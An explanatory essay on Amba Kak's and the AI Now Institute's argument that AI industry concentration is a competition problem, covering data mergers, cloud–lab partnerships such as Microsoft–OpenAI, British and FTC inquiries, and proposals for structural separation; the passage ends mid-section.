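# Amba Kak's antitrust and competition approach to AI industry concentration

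## Kak's first case for treating AI as a competition problem, 2021 to 2023

Amba Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation that has studied the social effects of artificial intelligence since 2017. Her central argument is that AI is a competition problem. A few large companies control the computing power, the cloud services and much of the data that AI depends on, and she argues that no government can govern AI without addressing that control. She has made the case mostly in joint work, especially with Sarah Myers West, the institute's other co-executive director.

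Kak and Myers West had both recently worked in government. In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought several members of the AI Now Institute into her office as advisers on AI. According to the institute, OpenAI released ChatGPT during the group's last month there. In April 2023, Kak and Myers West (2023) drew on that period in *Confronting Tech Power* to argue that the core problem with AI is the economic and political power of the companies behind it.

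Their argument depends on what a company needs to offer an AI product such as a chatbot: specialised chips, data centres to run them in, data to train on, a model, and a way to reach customers. These layers make up the AI supply chain. Few companies own enough compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Most others rent it from a hyperscaler, meaning Amazon, Microsoft or Google in their role as cloud providers. These three companies also build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run, and own search engines, office software and shops through which those products reach people. Together with Meta, and on some lists Apple, they are the companies that Kak and others call Big Tech. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) placed these five firms across the whole chain in a diagram that the AI Now Institute later reproduced.

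### The competition law involved

Two federal agencies, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC, enforce American competition law, or antitrust. The DOJ enforces the Sherman Act of 1890 through civil suits and, for offences such as price fixing, criminal prosecution. The FTC enforces a 1914 statute whose Section 5 forbids "unfair methods of competition", and it also protects consumers against deception and unfair treatment. Both agencies review mergers, and they divide the deals.

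In merger review, the agencies judge a deal by its likely effects. Companies planning a large deal must notify the agencies and wait, and the agencies can sue to stop a deal that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. A monopolisation case, which takes years, concerns a company that already has power. Size alone is legal, so the government must prove both that the company holds monopoly power and that it won or kept that power by shutting rivals out rather than by offering something better.

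The antitrust chapter of the 2023 report, which the AI Now Institute also published separately, blames much of Big Tech's growth on how officials have read antitrust laws since the 1980s. Under the "consumer welfare standard", enforcers mostly tolerated corporate consolidation unless it raised prices. The chapter argues that this test works badly where users pay nothing. Defenders of the standard can answer that it also covers quality, and that a free service gets worse when it takes more of its users' privacy. This point matters for the data mergers discussed below.

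When the government wins an antitrust case, it needs a remedy. A structural remedy changes what a company owns or which markets it may enter. In January 2023, for instance, the DOJ sued Google over its advertising technology and asked the court to make it sell its Ad Manager suite and its advertising exchange. A behavioural remedy orders or forbids certain conduct but leaves the company whole. Amazon accepted one from the European Commission in December 2022, promising among other things to treat all sellers equally when choosing which offer fills the "Buy Box" on a product page. Behavioural remedies are easier to obtain, but someone has to keep checking that the company obeys. Kak and Myers West wanted both kinds, and wanted the United States to use structural remedies more than it recently had.

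### Three advantages, and "no AI without Big Tech"

Kak and Myers West trace Big Tech's position in AI to three advantages, the first of which is data. Companies that observe the most behaviour across the most services have a head start in building consumer AI products, and they have used acquisitions to widen their lead. They have also expanded into health, education and credit, where they collect more data.

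Compute also favours large companies. Training and running large models is expensive. Chips, suitable sites for data centres and engineers who know how to use this infrastructure are all scarce, and large operators get more out of each. Even Microsoft was rationing servers among its AI teams in early 2023 so that it could run GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Only a handful of companies own infrastructure on this scale, so start-ups are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that license its servers and usually compete with one another to be bought by one of the big firms.

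The third advantage is geopolitical. Politicians and executives increasingly describe AI companies as national assets that government should support and never restrain, because they are in a race with China. Kak and Myers West object that this equates the continued dominance of a few companies with American economic strength.

The report lists these advantages separately, but its examples show how they reinforce one another. Revenue from data-rich services pays for the companies' data centres. Renting out those data centres turns potential rivals into customers, some of whom they later acquire, along with their staff and data. Talk of a race with China gives politicians a reason to leave this arrangement alone and brings the companies more public money and goodwill.

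The report's most concrete example of a company using one layer of the chain to protect another is Microsoft's licensing of data from its search engine, Bing. Smaller search services license this data because they cannot build a comparable index of the web themselves. In March 2023 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had threatened to restrict access for customers who used the data in their own AI search tools. Kak and Myers West interpret this as Microsoft punishing customers for developing possible competitors to GPT-4, which was made by a company Microsoft had invested in. The episode shows how a supplier can put pressure on customers it also competes with. But the evidence is a report of a threat, and Kak and Myers West do not show that it caused a rival product to fail.

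Kak and Myers West conclude from this that "there is no AI without Big Tech". The report cites estimates of $3 million a month to run ChatGPT, which was an outside researcher's rough figure, and $20 million in computing costs to train PaLM, a large Google model. Well-funded start-ups can raise such sums, but the conclusion is still forceful because they will probably spend the money with a hyperscaler. Kak and Myers West also expect incumbents to keep a lead in experience and expertise even if costs fall, though they call this prospect hotly contested. They doubt that open-source models do much to reduce this dependence, because a developer who can download the code still needs somewhere to run it, and because companies often use "open" to mean only paid access through an interface. The report makes a good case that AI developers depend on a few suppliers, but it does less to show that those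 suppliers, who also compete with each other, act as a single power.

### Data mergers

Kak and Myers West develop the argument about data furthest. They use "data merger" to mean an acquisition that a company makes largely for the information it brings. They list ten between 2007 and 2022, from Google's $3.1 billion purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick to Amazon's purchases in health care and household robots. Eight had gone through. Of the other two, the CMA had made Facebook sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and Amazon's bid for iRobot faced an impending European case.

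DoubleClick is their main example, because the harm came well after the purchase. When Google bought DoubleClick, it stressed that its privacy policies forbade combining its own data with data from other websites. The FTC let the deal through. In 2016, when users had fewer alternatives, Google dropped the restriction and began to join the data into a single identity for each user, which made its advertising tools far more precise. Facebook's purchase of Onavo, which ran a private-network app, gave it traffic data that revealed which rival apps were growing. That data played a significant part in Facebook's decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion.

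Existing law could have addressed some of this. During the DoubleClick review, the FTC heard testimony that a loss of privacy lowers the quality of a service, which harms consumers even under the narrow standard, but it did not take up the argument. The CMA came closer in the Giphy case, reasoning that Meta, Facebook's parent company, could require TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat to hand over more of their users' data to keep their access to the images. The CMA thus treated data as a source of market power that a company can use to worsen the terms it offers its rivals.

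### Why privacy rules and competition rules can work against each other

A regulator who thinks only about competition will order a company with too much data to share it, which spreads the data to more companies and harms everyone's privacy. Trying to stop companies from tracking people across the web, without considering competition, may hand the market to companies that can collect enough data on their own services because people already spend the day there. Kak and Myers West borrow the term "toxic competition" for markets in which more rivalry doesn't benefit users. They quote the legal scholar Maurice Stucke, who describes competition among advertising-funded platforms as "about us, not for us" because the firms compete to profile people and hold their attention.

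The strongest objection to their programme is that limits on data can favour the firms that already have it. A newcomer lacks an archive, a billion users to observe directly and a large compliance department, so a rule that makes new data harder to get may hurt it more than it hurts Google.

For one kind of rule the authors agree, and they use Google to make the point. Under pressure from European privacy law, Google proposed to stop relying on third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies track people across other firms' websites, and to replace them with a system of its own called the Privacy Sandbox. Publishers complained that they would lose advertising income while Google kept everything it learned from its own services. The CMA told Google that the plan would probably amount to an abuse of its dominant position, and in 2022 it settled for a set of promises, including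 internal barriers meant to give Google no better access to data than anyone else. To Kak and Myers West this shows the weakness of behavioural remedies. The public must either take Google's word or pay for expensive and untested ways of inspecting it. (Google has since given up the plan to remove third-party cookies, so their forecast of its effect never met a full test.)

Kak and Myers West reply to the objection by extending the limits to first-party data, meaning whatever a company records on its own services. If nobody may use such data for targeted advertising, owning the most popular services is less of an advantage. The legal tool is data minimisation, which limits what data a company collects, what it uses the data for, and how long it keeps it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already contains all three limits, but only as broad standards of necessity and proportionality,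 which overworked regulators struggle to enforce. After years of enforcement, nobody had settled whether earning more from advertising counts as a necessary purpose. Kak and Myers West therefore prefer bright-line rules, which prohibit a practice outright without requiring case-by-case proof of harm. Possible rules include bans on using personal data for targeted advertising and on collecting biometric data at work.

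The rules would affect incumbents mainly by limiting how they reuse data. A company with a search engine, an email service, a phone system and a video site benefits from the data each collects, and benefits further by combining it. If the law tied data to the purpose for which the company first collected it, the company would gain less from combining it and could not later use all of it to train a model. Limits on storage would reduce the data the company had already accumulated. A limit on new collection alone would do neither, so the reply to the objection holds only if lawmakers adopt the whole set of rules. Even then, the rules would take an advantage away from incumbents without giving newcomers the data they lack.

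Kak raised the subject in October 2023 when she testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce at a hearing on data and the use of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) cites her testimony to support the claim that data minimisation is needed to stop Big Tech from using AI as a catch-all reason to combine data across services and keep it for ever.

OpenAI owned neither a search engine nor a social network when it built ChatGPT, and developers could take much of the data they needed from the open web. The 2025 text addresses this difficulty by arguing that the open web is running out as a source. It says that websites are blocking data collectors, accurate and well-curated datasets are becoming scarce, and companies without private supplies will have to train on the output of other models, which the institute expects to get steadily worse. This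 forecast is the weakest part of the argument, because developers can check and filter machine-made data before training on it.

The remedies in the 2025 version do more about data that companies have already collected. One is algorithmic deletion, which requires a company that trained a model on unlawfully obtained data to destroy both the model and the data. The FTC had already imposed this on Everalbum, a photo-storage company, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app. It had also brought a case against Amazon for keeping recordings of children's voices to improve its Alexa assistant. These measures address the worry about existing archives better than anything in the 2023 report, but they cover only data that a company obtained or kept illegally.

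### Antitrust bills in place of audits

The antitrust chapter of 2023 recommended that Congress pass a package of bills that came out of a long House investigation of digital markets. The best known, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have banned self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products on a platform that its rivals also depend on. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have barred a dominant platform from buying a current or likely competitor unless the platform could show that the deal did not harm competition. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have gone furthest towards a structural remedy, by barring dominant platforms from owning businesses that put them in conflict with the companies using the platform. Another bill would have made it easier for users to move their data to a competing service.

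Only two minor measures became law, one on merger filing fees and one on where states may bring their cases. The AI Now Institute blamed a lobbying campaign for keeping the main bills from a Senate vote. The Congress that had considered them was over by April 2023, so supporters would have had to start again. The bills' drafters also had older targets in mind than the report did, namely online marketplaces, app stores and search rankings. The institute added rules written for cloud computing and foundation models to its programme only later.

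Kak and Myers West argue that a rule about who may gather data or own the computers is already a rule about AI, because AI is made up of data, models and large-scale computing power. They contrast this with the dominant policy approach at the time, which relied on audits, impact assessments and giving outside researchers access to company data.

They credit independent audits, such as the Gender Shades study of facial analysis software, with doing much to expose harm, and they think a regulator who inspects an algorithm for breach of a specific law knows what to look for. They are more doubtful about a general duty to audit, because nobody has agreed what counts as harm or how to measure it. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never agree to audit Facebook because she thought its harms were too diffuse to fit any template. Audits also tend to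 examine a system's technical performance and leave out the business model, and they put the work of finding faults on researchers and affected communities, who have the least money for it.

The report's greatest concern about audits was that the industry seemed comfortable with them. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all publicised their own auditing tools, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid off an entire AI ethics team. A company can treat a required procedure as a routine business expense. The report's best evidence that weak rules can displace strong ones comes from Washington state, where many campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition. The state instead passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that required audits and consultation.

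One example does not prove that the two approaches compete in general, and Kak and Myers West accepted that ideally both would be used. Readers who mainly fear a dangerous model have another reason to keep testing a priority, since a forced sale yields no information about what a model can do. Kak and Myers West counted that fear among the "far-off hypotheticals" that they said drew attention from present harm. But they still wanted models examined. They proposed that a company should have to prove its system was fit for release, much as makers of food and medicine must, and that some uses, such as reading employees' emotions, should be banned whatever an audit found.

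## Scrutiny of partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, 2023 to early 2025

Over the two years after the 2023 report, the dispute about Big Tech's hold on compute shifted to partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. In these deals, a large cloud company gives an AI developer money or compute in return for some mix of equity, revenue, access to models and guaranteed cloud spending. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic got most of the attention. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the publicly reported sums.

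| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the lab reportedly promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's servers than Google had invested in it. Anthropic had to buy compute from some provider anyway, but the size of the investment alone is a poor guide to which company was paying the other more.

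### What the contracts contain

Cloud companies gain less formal power from the investment itself than its size suggests. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, up to a reported cap of $92 billion, but could not appoint a director.

Much of the money then returns to the hyperscaler. It can invest in cloud credits, which the lab can use only on the hyperscaler's servers, or in cash, with the lab committing to spend a set amount on its cloud. FTC staff called this "circular spending". Suppose a hyperscaler invests $4 billion and the lab promises to buy $4 billion of cloud services over five years, which is roughly what Amazon and Anthropic reportedly agreed in 2023. The hyperscaler gets its cash back as revenue and keeps the shares, so its net cost is the cost of providing the servers. One of the cloud companies wrote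 internally that it had little to lose even if the lab failed, because it could rent the servers to somebody else or use them itself.

One company had told the press that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. Internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked. One of them listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal.

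An exclusivity clause limits the lab to buying compute from its cloud partner. Weaker versions give the partner a right of first refusal or require parity. In at least one of the three partnerships, the lab could not release a model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better model for its own customers. A revenue share entitles the partner to a percentage of the lab's sales, even while the lab is losing money.

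FTC staff learned most about the cloud companies' access to the labs' technology and business information. Several partnerships gave the cloud company some of the lab's core technology, in certain cases with rights to test or sell it. At least one let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company saw weekly revenue data, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. All three cloud companies also develop models, so a lab that signs such terms gives a competitor useful knowledge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work.

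Some deals also provide for consultation, advance notice of important decisions, or a place at board meetings, either as a voting director or as an observer who can only attend and listen.

A hyperscaler can get a good deal of control over a lab from such terms without buying it. A sole supplier of compute can hold up a product by delivering servers late. If the lab needs its partner's consent before it licenses a model, the partner can veto the lab's other alliances. A lab that cannot pay for its next model without more of the same investor's money will listen to that investor, regardless of who sits on its board.

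Merger reviewers may never see these partnerships. American companies must notify the agencies mainly when they buy voting shares, assets, or a controlling stake in a partnership or limited liability company. Non-voting shares and long supply contracts mostly don't require notification. The agencies can still challenge an acquisition that didn't require it, but they have to learn of the acquisition first. In an earlier study, the FTC counted 616 deals by the five largest technology companies, over about a decade, that fell outside the notification rules. Germany had a similar gap. Its cartel office decided in September 2023 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI as early as 2019, but that the investment had not met the threshold for notification, according to ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

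### Microsoft and OpenAI up to January 2025

The fullest public account of Microsoft's terms with OpenAI is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), though the authority blacked out many passages. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA gives the total as $13 billion, so the 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion. In its filing for the quarter ending in September 2024, Microsoft gives the same total but calls it "total funding commitments", so it is unclear how much it had paid by then. Microsoft invested again in October 2024, putting in $750 million according to press reports.

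OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider when it announced their partnership on 22 July 2019. In January 2023, Microsoft announced that the exclusivity would extend to all of OpenAI's research, products and developer services. OpenAI also had to buy a series of dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft. The 2023 agreement had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030.

Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept identical rights. The licence excluded, among other things, artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of what people can). Both companies could sell products based on the models, within limits that the CMA did not disclose. From December 2023 to July 2024, Microsoft could also send a non-voting observer to the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI.

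On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI still had to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to run the service that sells developers access to its models. The same day OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in computing infrastructure.

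Neither authority published the revenue share. FTC staff confirmed that more than one partnership included revenue sharing but blacked out the details, and the CMA noted only that Microsoft and OpenAI each shared revenue with the other. Press reports put OpenAI's payment at 20% of its revenue. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.5 billion, so 20% of all of it would have been about $700 million.

A lab also pays its partner for compute. In the illustrative table below, every figure except the reported 20% is assumed.

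*Illustration: what a cloud partner receives for each $100 of a lab's revenue*

| Lab's compute bill | Bought from the partner | Cloud fees to the partner | Revenue share | Partner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | All | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| $60 | Half | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| $120 | All | $120 | $20 | $140 |

The first two rows differ by $30, the extra sales the partner would get from exclusivity. In the last row, the lab spends its investors' money on compute faster than customers replace it, so the partner takes in more than the lab earns. These amounts are receipts rather than profits, since the partner has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, and Microsoft also shared some revenue with OpenAI.

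### The OpenAI crisis and the case in the press

Around spring 2023, Myers West, with contributions from Kak, addressed regulators directly in the Financial Times piece *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI*. She pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and even Hugging Face, known for open-source AI, had contracts with the hyperscalers. She was also worried about distribution, not just compute. Amazon had just launched Bedrock, a cloud service that offers its own models alongside other companies' models, so Amazon would compete with firms that relied on its platform.

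Myers West wanted the authorities to act before the market settled. She said they should hold Microsoft to account for restricting rivals' use of its search data, and adopt "structural interventions" against concentration in the cloud. Despite the title, she did not specify which businesses to split. She cited the FTC's challenge to Meta's purchase of Within, a virtual-reality studio, as a sign that the agency was willing to act early. The FTC had already lost that case in court, which suggests that it is hard to prove harm that has not happened yet.

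On 15 November 2023 the Open Markets Institute, an American antimonopoly group, and the AI Now Institute held an event in Washington with FTC and DOJ officials. Many of the speakers argued that existing competition policy offered workable tools. Two days later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Microsoft had less than an hour's notice that OpenAI's board was firing Altman. On 19 November it announced it had hired him to lead a new research lab. The next day most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft then confirmed it would hire any of them who wanted to join. By the evening of 21 November OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

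Kak, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2023) took the episode as proof of their argument in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, published in MIT Technology Review on 5 December. They described Microsoft's "quiet but firm dominance" over OpenAI and concluded that "those with the money make the rules". They thought Microsoft's leverage came much more from its compute, data and market reach than from the non-voting board seat it had just gained. They expected other small companies to fall into line.

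They called for "significant intervention" but warned that government policy often entrenches the largest companies. Their example was Microsoft's promise to invest £2.5 billion in British cloud infrastructure, which they interpreted as an attempt to weaken a CMA investigation of the cloud market. They offered no direct evidence of that motive. They also described OpenAI as licensing its models exclusively to Microsoft, without mentioning the rights OpenAI had kept.

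The CMA later reviewed internal documents from both companies and judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the crisis. Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board and did not have a decisive say over the new board. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition.

The episode is good evidence that Microsoft could protect its interests quickly. The staff's threat to leave was credible largely because Microsoft had jobs, compute and a licence ready for them. The episode is weaker evidence that Microsoft dominated OpenAI, because Microsoft learned of the dismissal only an hour before everyone else.

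In March 2024, the Financial Times asked Kak about the start-ups Inflection and Mistral, which had both made deals with Microsoft. Speaking for the AI Now Institute, she predicted that infrastructure and access to consumers would matter more than having the best model.

### The British merger inquiries

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 December 2023, mainly because of the crisis at OpenAI. British law recognises three levels of control over another company: material influence over its policy, de facto control (the ability to determine that policy), and full legal control. The CMA can review a deal that creates any of these or moves a company up a level, but it has only four months to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation once the deal is complete and the facts are known.

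Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA did not investigate then, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by 2023 it was too late to do so. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to influence the company's commercial policy. Microsoft's influence over compute had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence. In September 2024, it said Microsoft had leverage over five critical inputs, though by then the two companies were reworking their relationship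 and OpenAI had a reason to complain.

OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by launching a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers and raising money from other investors. On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA lacked the power to review the partnership. It gave particular weight to the looser compute terms that Microsoft had announced six weeks earlier. The CMA also made clear that its decision did not clear the partnership of harming competition, because it had not assessed that question.

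Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove blamed politics, telling the BBC that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister "to defang our competition regulator", according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The decision suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the CMA could not examine Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, though it agreed the influence was substantial, because Microsoft had acquired it too long ago.

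The CMA had already closed inquiries into Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection, and into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Only the Inflection deal counted as a merger. Microsoft had hired much of the start-up's staff and licensed its technology, and the CMA cleared the deal.

### What the FTC documented

In July 2024 the heads of the FTC, the DOJ's antitrust division, the CMA and the European Commission's competition department issued a joint statement on generative AI. They warned that large companies could use partnerships and investments to co-opt competitive threats, though they said some of these deals might do no harm. They endorsed the principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice, but the statement created no new powers or duties.

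The FTC was by then halfway through a 6(b) study, an inquiry in which it can compel companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to provide their contracts, their reasons for the deals, senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition, and whatever they had given to other governments. The companies supplied material until September, and the FTC published the staff's findings on 17 January 2025.

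The study established that the terms existed and that some of the companies valued them for strategic reasons. Outsiders had known of many of these terms only through press reports. Staff anonymised much of the evidence, so a clause reported in "at least one" partnership could belong to any of the three. Readers therefore cannot piece together a whole contract from the study, and the harshest terms may not all come from one deal.

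Staff listed possible effects of the partnerships as "areas to watch". A hyperscaler might favour its partner when compute is scarce. One hyperscaler wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. A lab might also find it hard to leave its cloud partner. Public code suggests that OpenAI was still moving to Azure 17 months after the 2019 deal, and developers who write software for Amazon's AI chips have to rewrite parts of it for other chips. Hyperscalers might also use what they learn from labs to compete with them, a risk that one company described internally as "cloning".

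These are reasons for suspicion, and staff did not present them as proof. The start-ups could not get enough chips during a general shortage, and staff did not show that any hyperscaler had turned a customer away to protect its partner. Staff had no evidence from rival labs or other companies outside the three deals, and they wrote that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope.

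Khan went further in the FTC's press release, saying that partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. Two Republican commissioners thought even the staff's more cautious study went too far. Ferguson (2025), in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, voted to publish the study but told readers to skip the "areas to watch" or to read them "with tremendous skepticism". Melissa Holyoak joined him and also issued her own statement. Ferguson, who became chair three days later, still wanted the FTC to stop incumbents from controlling AI developers to limit competition. He disagreed with the staff about the evidence, but his aim was close to Kak's.

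### Whether the deals helped competition

The companies' defenders argue that these partnerships created the competition that Kak and her colleagues wanted. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft's Partnership* (2023) that OpenAI needed outside support to pay for compute, and that Microsoft "provided the resources for OpenAI to become the company it is today". Ferguson thought AI might be the most significant challenge to Big Tech's dominance since it began.

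Economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA) found in *Contested Ground* (2025) that the data feedback loops behind the dominance of search engines and social networks seemed largely absent from generative AI, and that independent start-ups were investing to catch up with the leaders. They also found more concentration in the upstream layers of the supply chain. CRA had advised Microsoft in the British inquiry, which is a reason for caution about the findings on feedback loops and start-ups, though hardly about the one on upstream concentration.

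Both sides accept that if labs could not get enough compute without a hyperscaler, the hyperscalers' deals made the labs possible. They disagree over whether a lab that begins this way can become an independent competitor. OpenAI's record up to early 2025 suggests that it can, at least once it has a product that other investors want to fund. Anthropic took money from two rival hyperscalers, which presumably left it less dependent on either. Inflection, by contrast, lost its chief executive, who went to run Microsoft's consumer AI division.

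The defence also justifies the funding better than the conditions attached to it. Microsoft's funding helps explain how OpenAI could train GPT-4, but it does not show that Microsoft had to be the only cloud provider. Perhaps no investor would have risked $10 billion without such terms, and a company that builds a supercomputer for one customer has good reason to want that customer bound to it. But one of the hyperscalers believed it could resell its servers if its partner lab failed. FTC staff could not tell whether labs could have obtained the capital and compute without accepting the other terms, and the AI Now Institute's later proposal to ban such partnerships altogether depends heavily on the answer.

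## The 2025 programme of structural separation

In June 2025 Kak and Myers West published *Artificial Power* with Kate Brennan, a colleague at the AI Now Institute. They still held that there is no AI without Big Tech, but since 2023 OpenAI had become able to buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors, and a Chinese start-up had built a strong model cheaply. They had to explain why neither development had weakened Big Tech's dominance. They also proposed a much longer list of competition rules, centred on structural separation, which would bar a company in one layer of the AI supply chain from owning or operating a business in another.

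### From exclusivity to mutual dependence

The AI Now Institute describes the partnerships between hyperscalers and labs as moving from exclusivity to "mutual dependence". Microsoft had given up exclusivity with OpenAI but kept its other main rights. Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. OpenAI officials had reportedly proposed invoking it.

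This claim is more modest than the one Kak, Myers West and Whittaker made after the crisis at OpenAI, when they wrote of Microsoft's dominance. If each side can seriously damage the other, the relationship looks more like hard bargaining than control.

The 2025 argument focuses more on how companies reach customers. As models become cheaper and more alike, the company that already supplies the search engine, the office software or the phone has an advantage in selling AI. Google put its Gemini model into search, where a federal judge had ruled in 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly. A consulting firm that already relies on Google's cloud will find it easiest to build Gemini into its work for governments.

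The trial over remedies for Google's search monopoly was another example. OpenAI offered to buy Chrome, Google's browser. The head of Perplexity, an AI search company, said he would want to buy it too, but then took care not to antagonise Google, on which his company depended. The AI Now Institute concludes that AI start-ups cannot reach a mass market without Big Tech's infrastructure, though ChatGPT won hundreds of millions of users largely through OpenAI's own website and app. The argument is stronger for business software, where customers tend to buy AI from the company that already holds their documents and email.

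### The reply to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, which was comparable to OpenAI's latest model but needed a fraction of the compute. If good models need little compute, owning most of it should matter less.

The AI Now Institute replies that hyperscalers gain either way. While compute is scarce, they control the supply. If it becomes cheap, their costs fall and customers use more AI, much of it on the hyperscalers' servers. Economists call this increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal. The institute adds that R1's low cost covered only its final training run, that its reasoning needs a lot of compute for each answer, and that many people believed DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's o1 model.

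Cheaper AI raises a cloud company's revenue only if use grows faster than the price falls. Suppose a customer pays $10,000 for a million queries, and a better model cuts the price of each query by 90%. If the customer then makes eight million queries, the bill falls to $8,000, but at twenty million it rises to $20,000. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were betting on that kind of growth when they planned to spend about $300 billion on data centres in 2025, up from $180 billion across Big Tech the year before. The institute notes that specialised AI data centres are hard to reuse if demand disappoints.

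Higher revenue would not show that the market is concentrated, because a bigger market can also be more competitive. DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, so customers can run it on any company's servers. The institute also points out that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day Nvidia's fell by nearly 17%. But shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company also fell, so investors did not treat hyperscalers in general as winners.

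*Artificial Power* also makes two claims about DeepSeek that are hard to reconcile. Its first chapter, the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), cites R1 as evidence that developers can match the leading models without anything like American scale. Its chapter on the market argues that such performance still depends on scale. The second claim is convincing for the most capable models, which remain very expensive to develop, but weaker for everyday uses, where a cheap and slightly older model may be enough.

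### The competition tool kit

The AI Now Institute wants what it calls a "sharp-edged competition tool kit". It says many of the measures might require legislation and suggests that states could try them first. The last column of the table below compares each measure with existing federal law.

| Measure | What it would do | Would it need new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Keep cloud companies out of foundation models. Make Big Tech companies divest their cloud businesses. Keep foundation-model companies out of other AI-related markets. Stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. | Yes, except where a court orders it after a company loses an antitrust case |
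| Control of partnerships and mergers | Restrict hyperscalers' deals with AI start-ups or review them in advance. Ban shared board members. Examine purchases of datasets closely. | Partly. Agencies can already challenge harmful acquisitions, but a general duty to report these deals would need Congress |
| Bright-line rules for cloud companies | Ban self-preferencing and better terms for one customer than for a similar one. Ban the use of hosted customers' data to compete with them. Ban penalties for customers who develop rival products. | Mostly. Agencies can attack such conduct now, but must prove each case |
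| Bright-line rules for foundation-model companies | Ban self-preferencing and unequal terms. Require models to work across different clouds. | Mostly, for the same reason |
| Private lawsuits | Encourage workers, customers and companies to sue together | No |

Separation is an old idea in American law. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railway that also mined coal had a reason to mistreat other mines. A cloud company that makes its own models has a similar reason to mistreat the labs that rent its servers.

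The rules on partnerships would cover credit arrangements, deals that companies keep below the notification threshold, and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The institute's examples of small acquisitions that were not reviewed are OpenAI's purchase of Rockset and Nvidia's purchases of Deci AI and OctoAI. A rule limited to hyperscalers would not have covered these purchases, because neither OpenAI nor Nvidia is a hyperscaler.

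Existing law already forbids one person from serving as a director of two large competitors, but it does not clearly cover board observers or a director shared with a supplier. Private parties can already sue for three times their losses. A start-up that depends on a hyperscaler's servers may hesitate to sue, which is presumably why the institute wants plaintiffs to work together. The institute also wants the government to stop buying AI from companies that repeatedly break the law, including antitrust law.

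### The link to the Google search case

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the AI Now Institute goes beyond partnership review and proposes banning hyperscalers from investing in or partnering with AI companies that compete with them. It credits the idea to the DOJ's case against Google's search monopoly.

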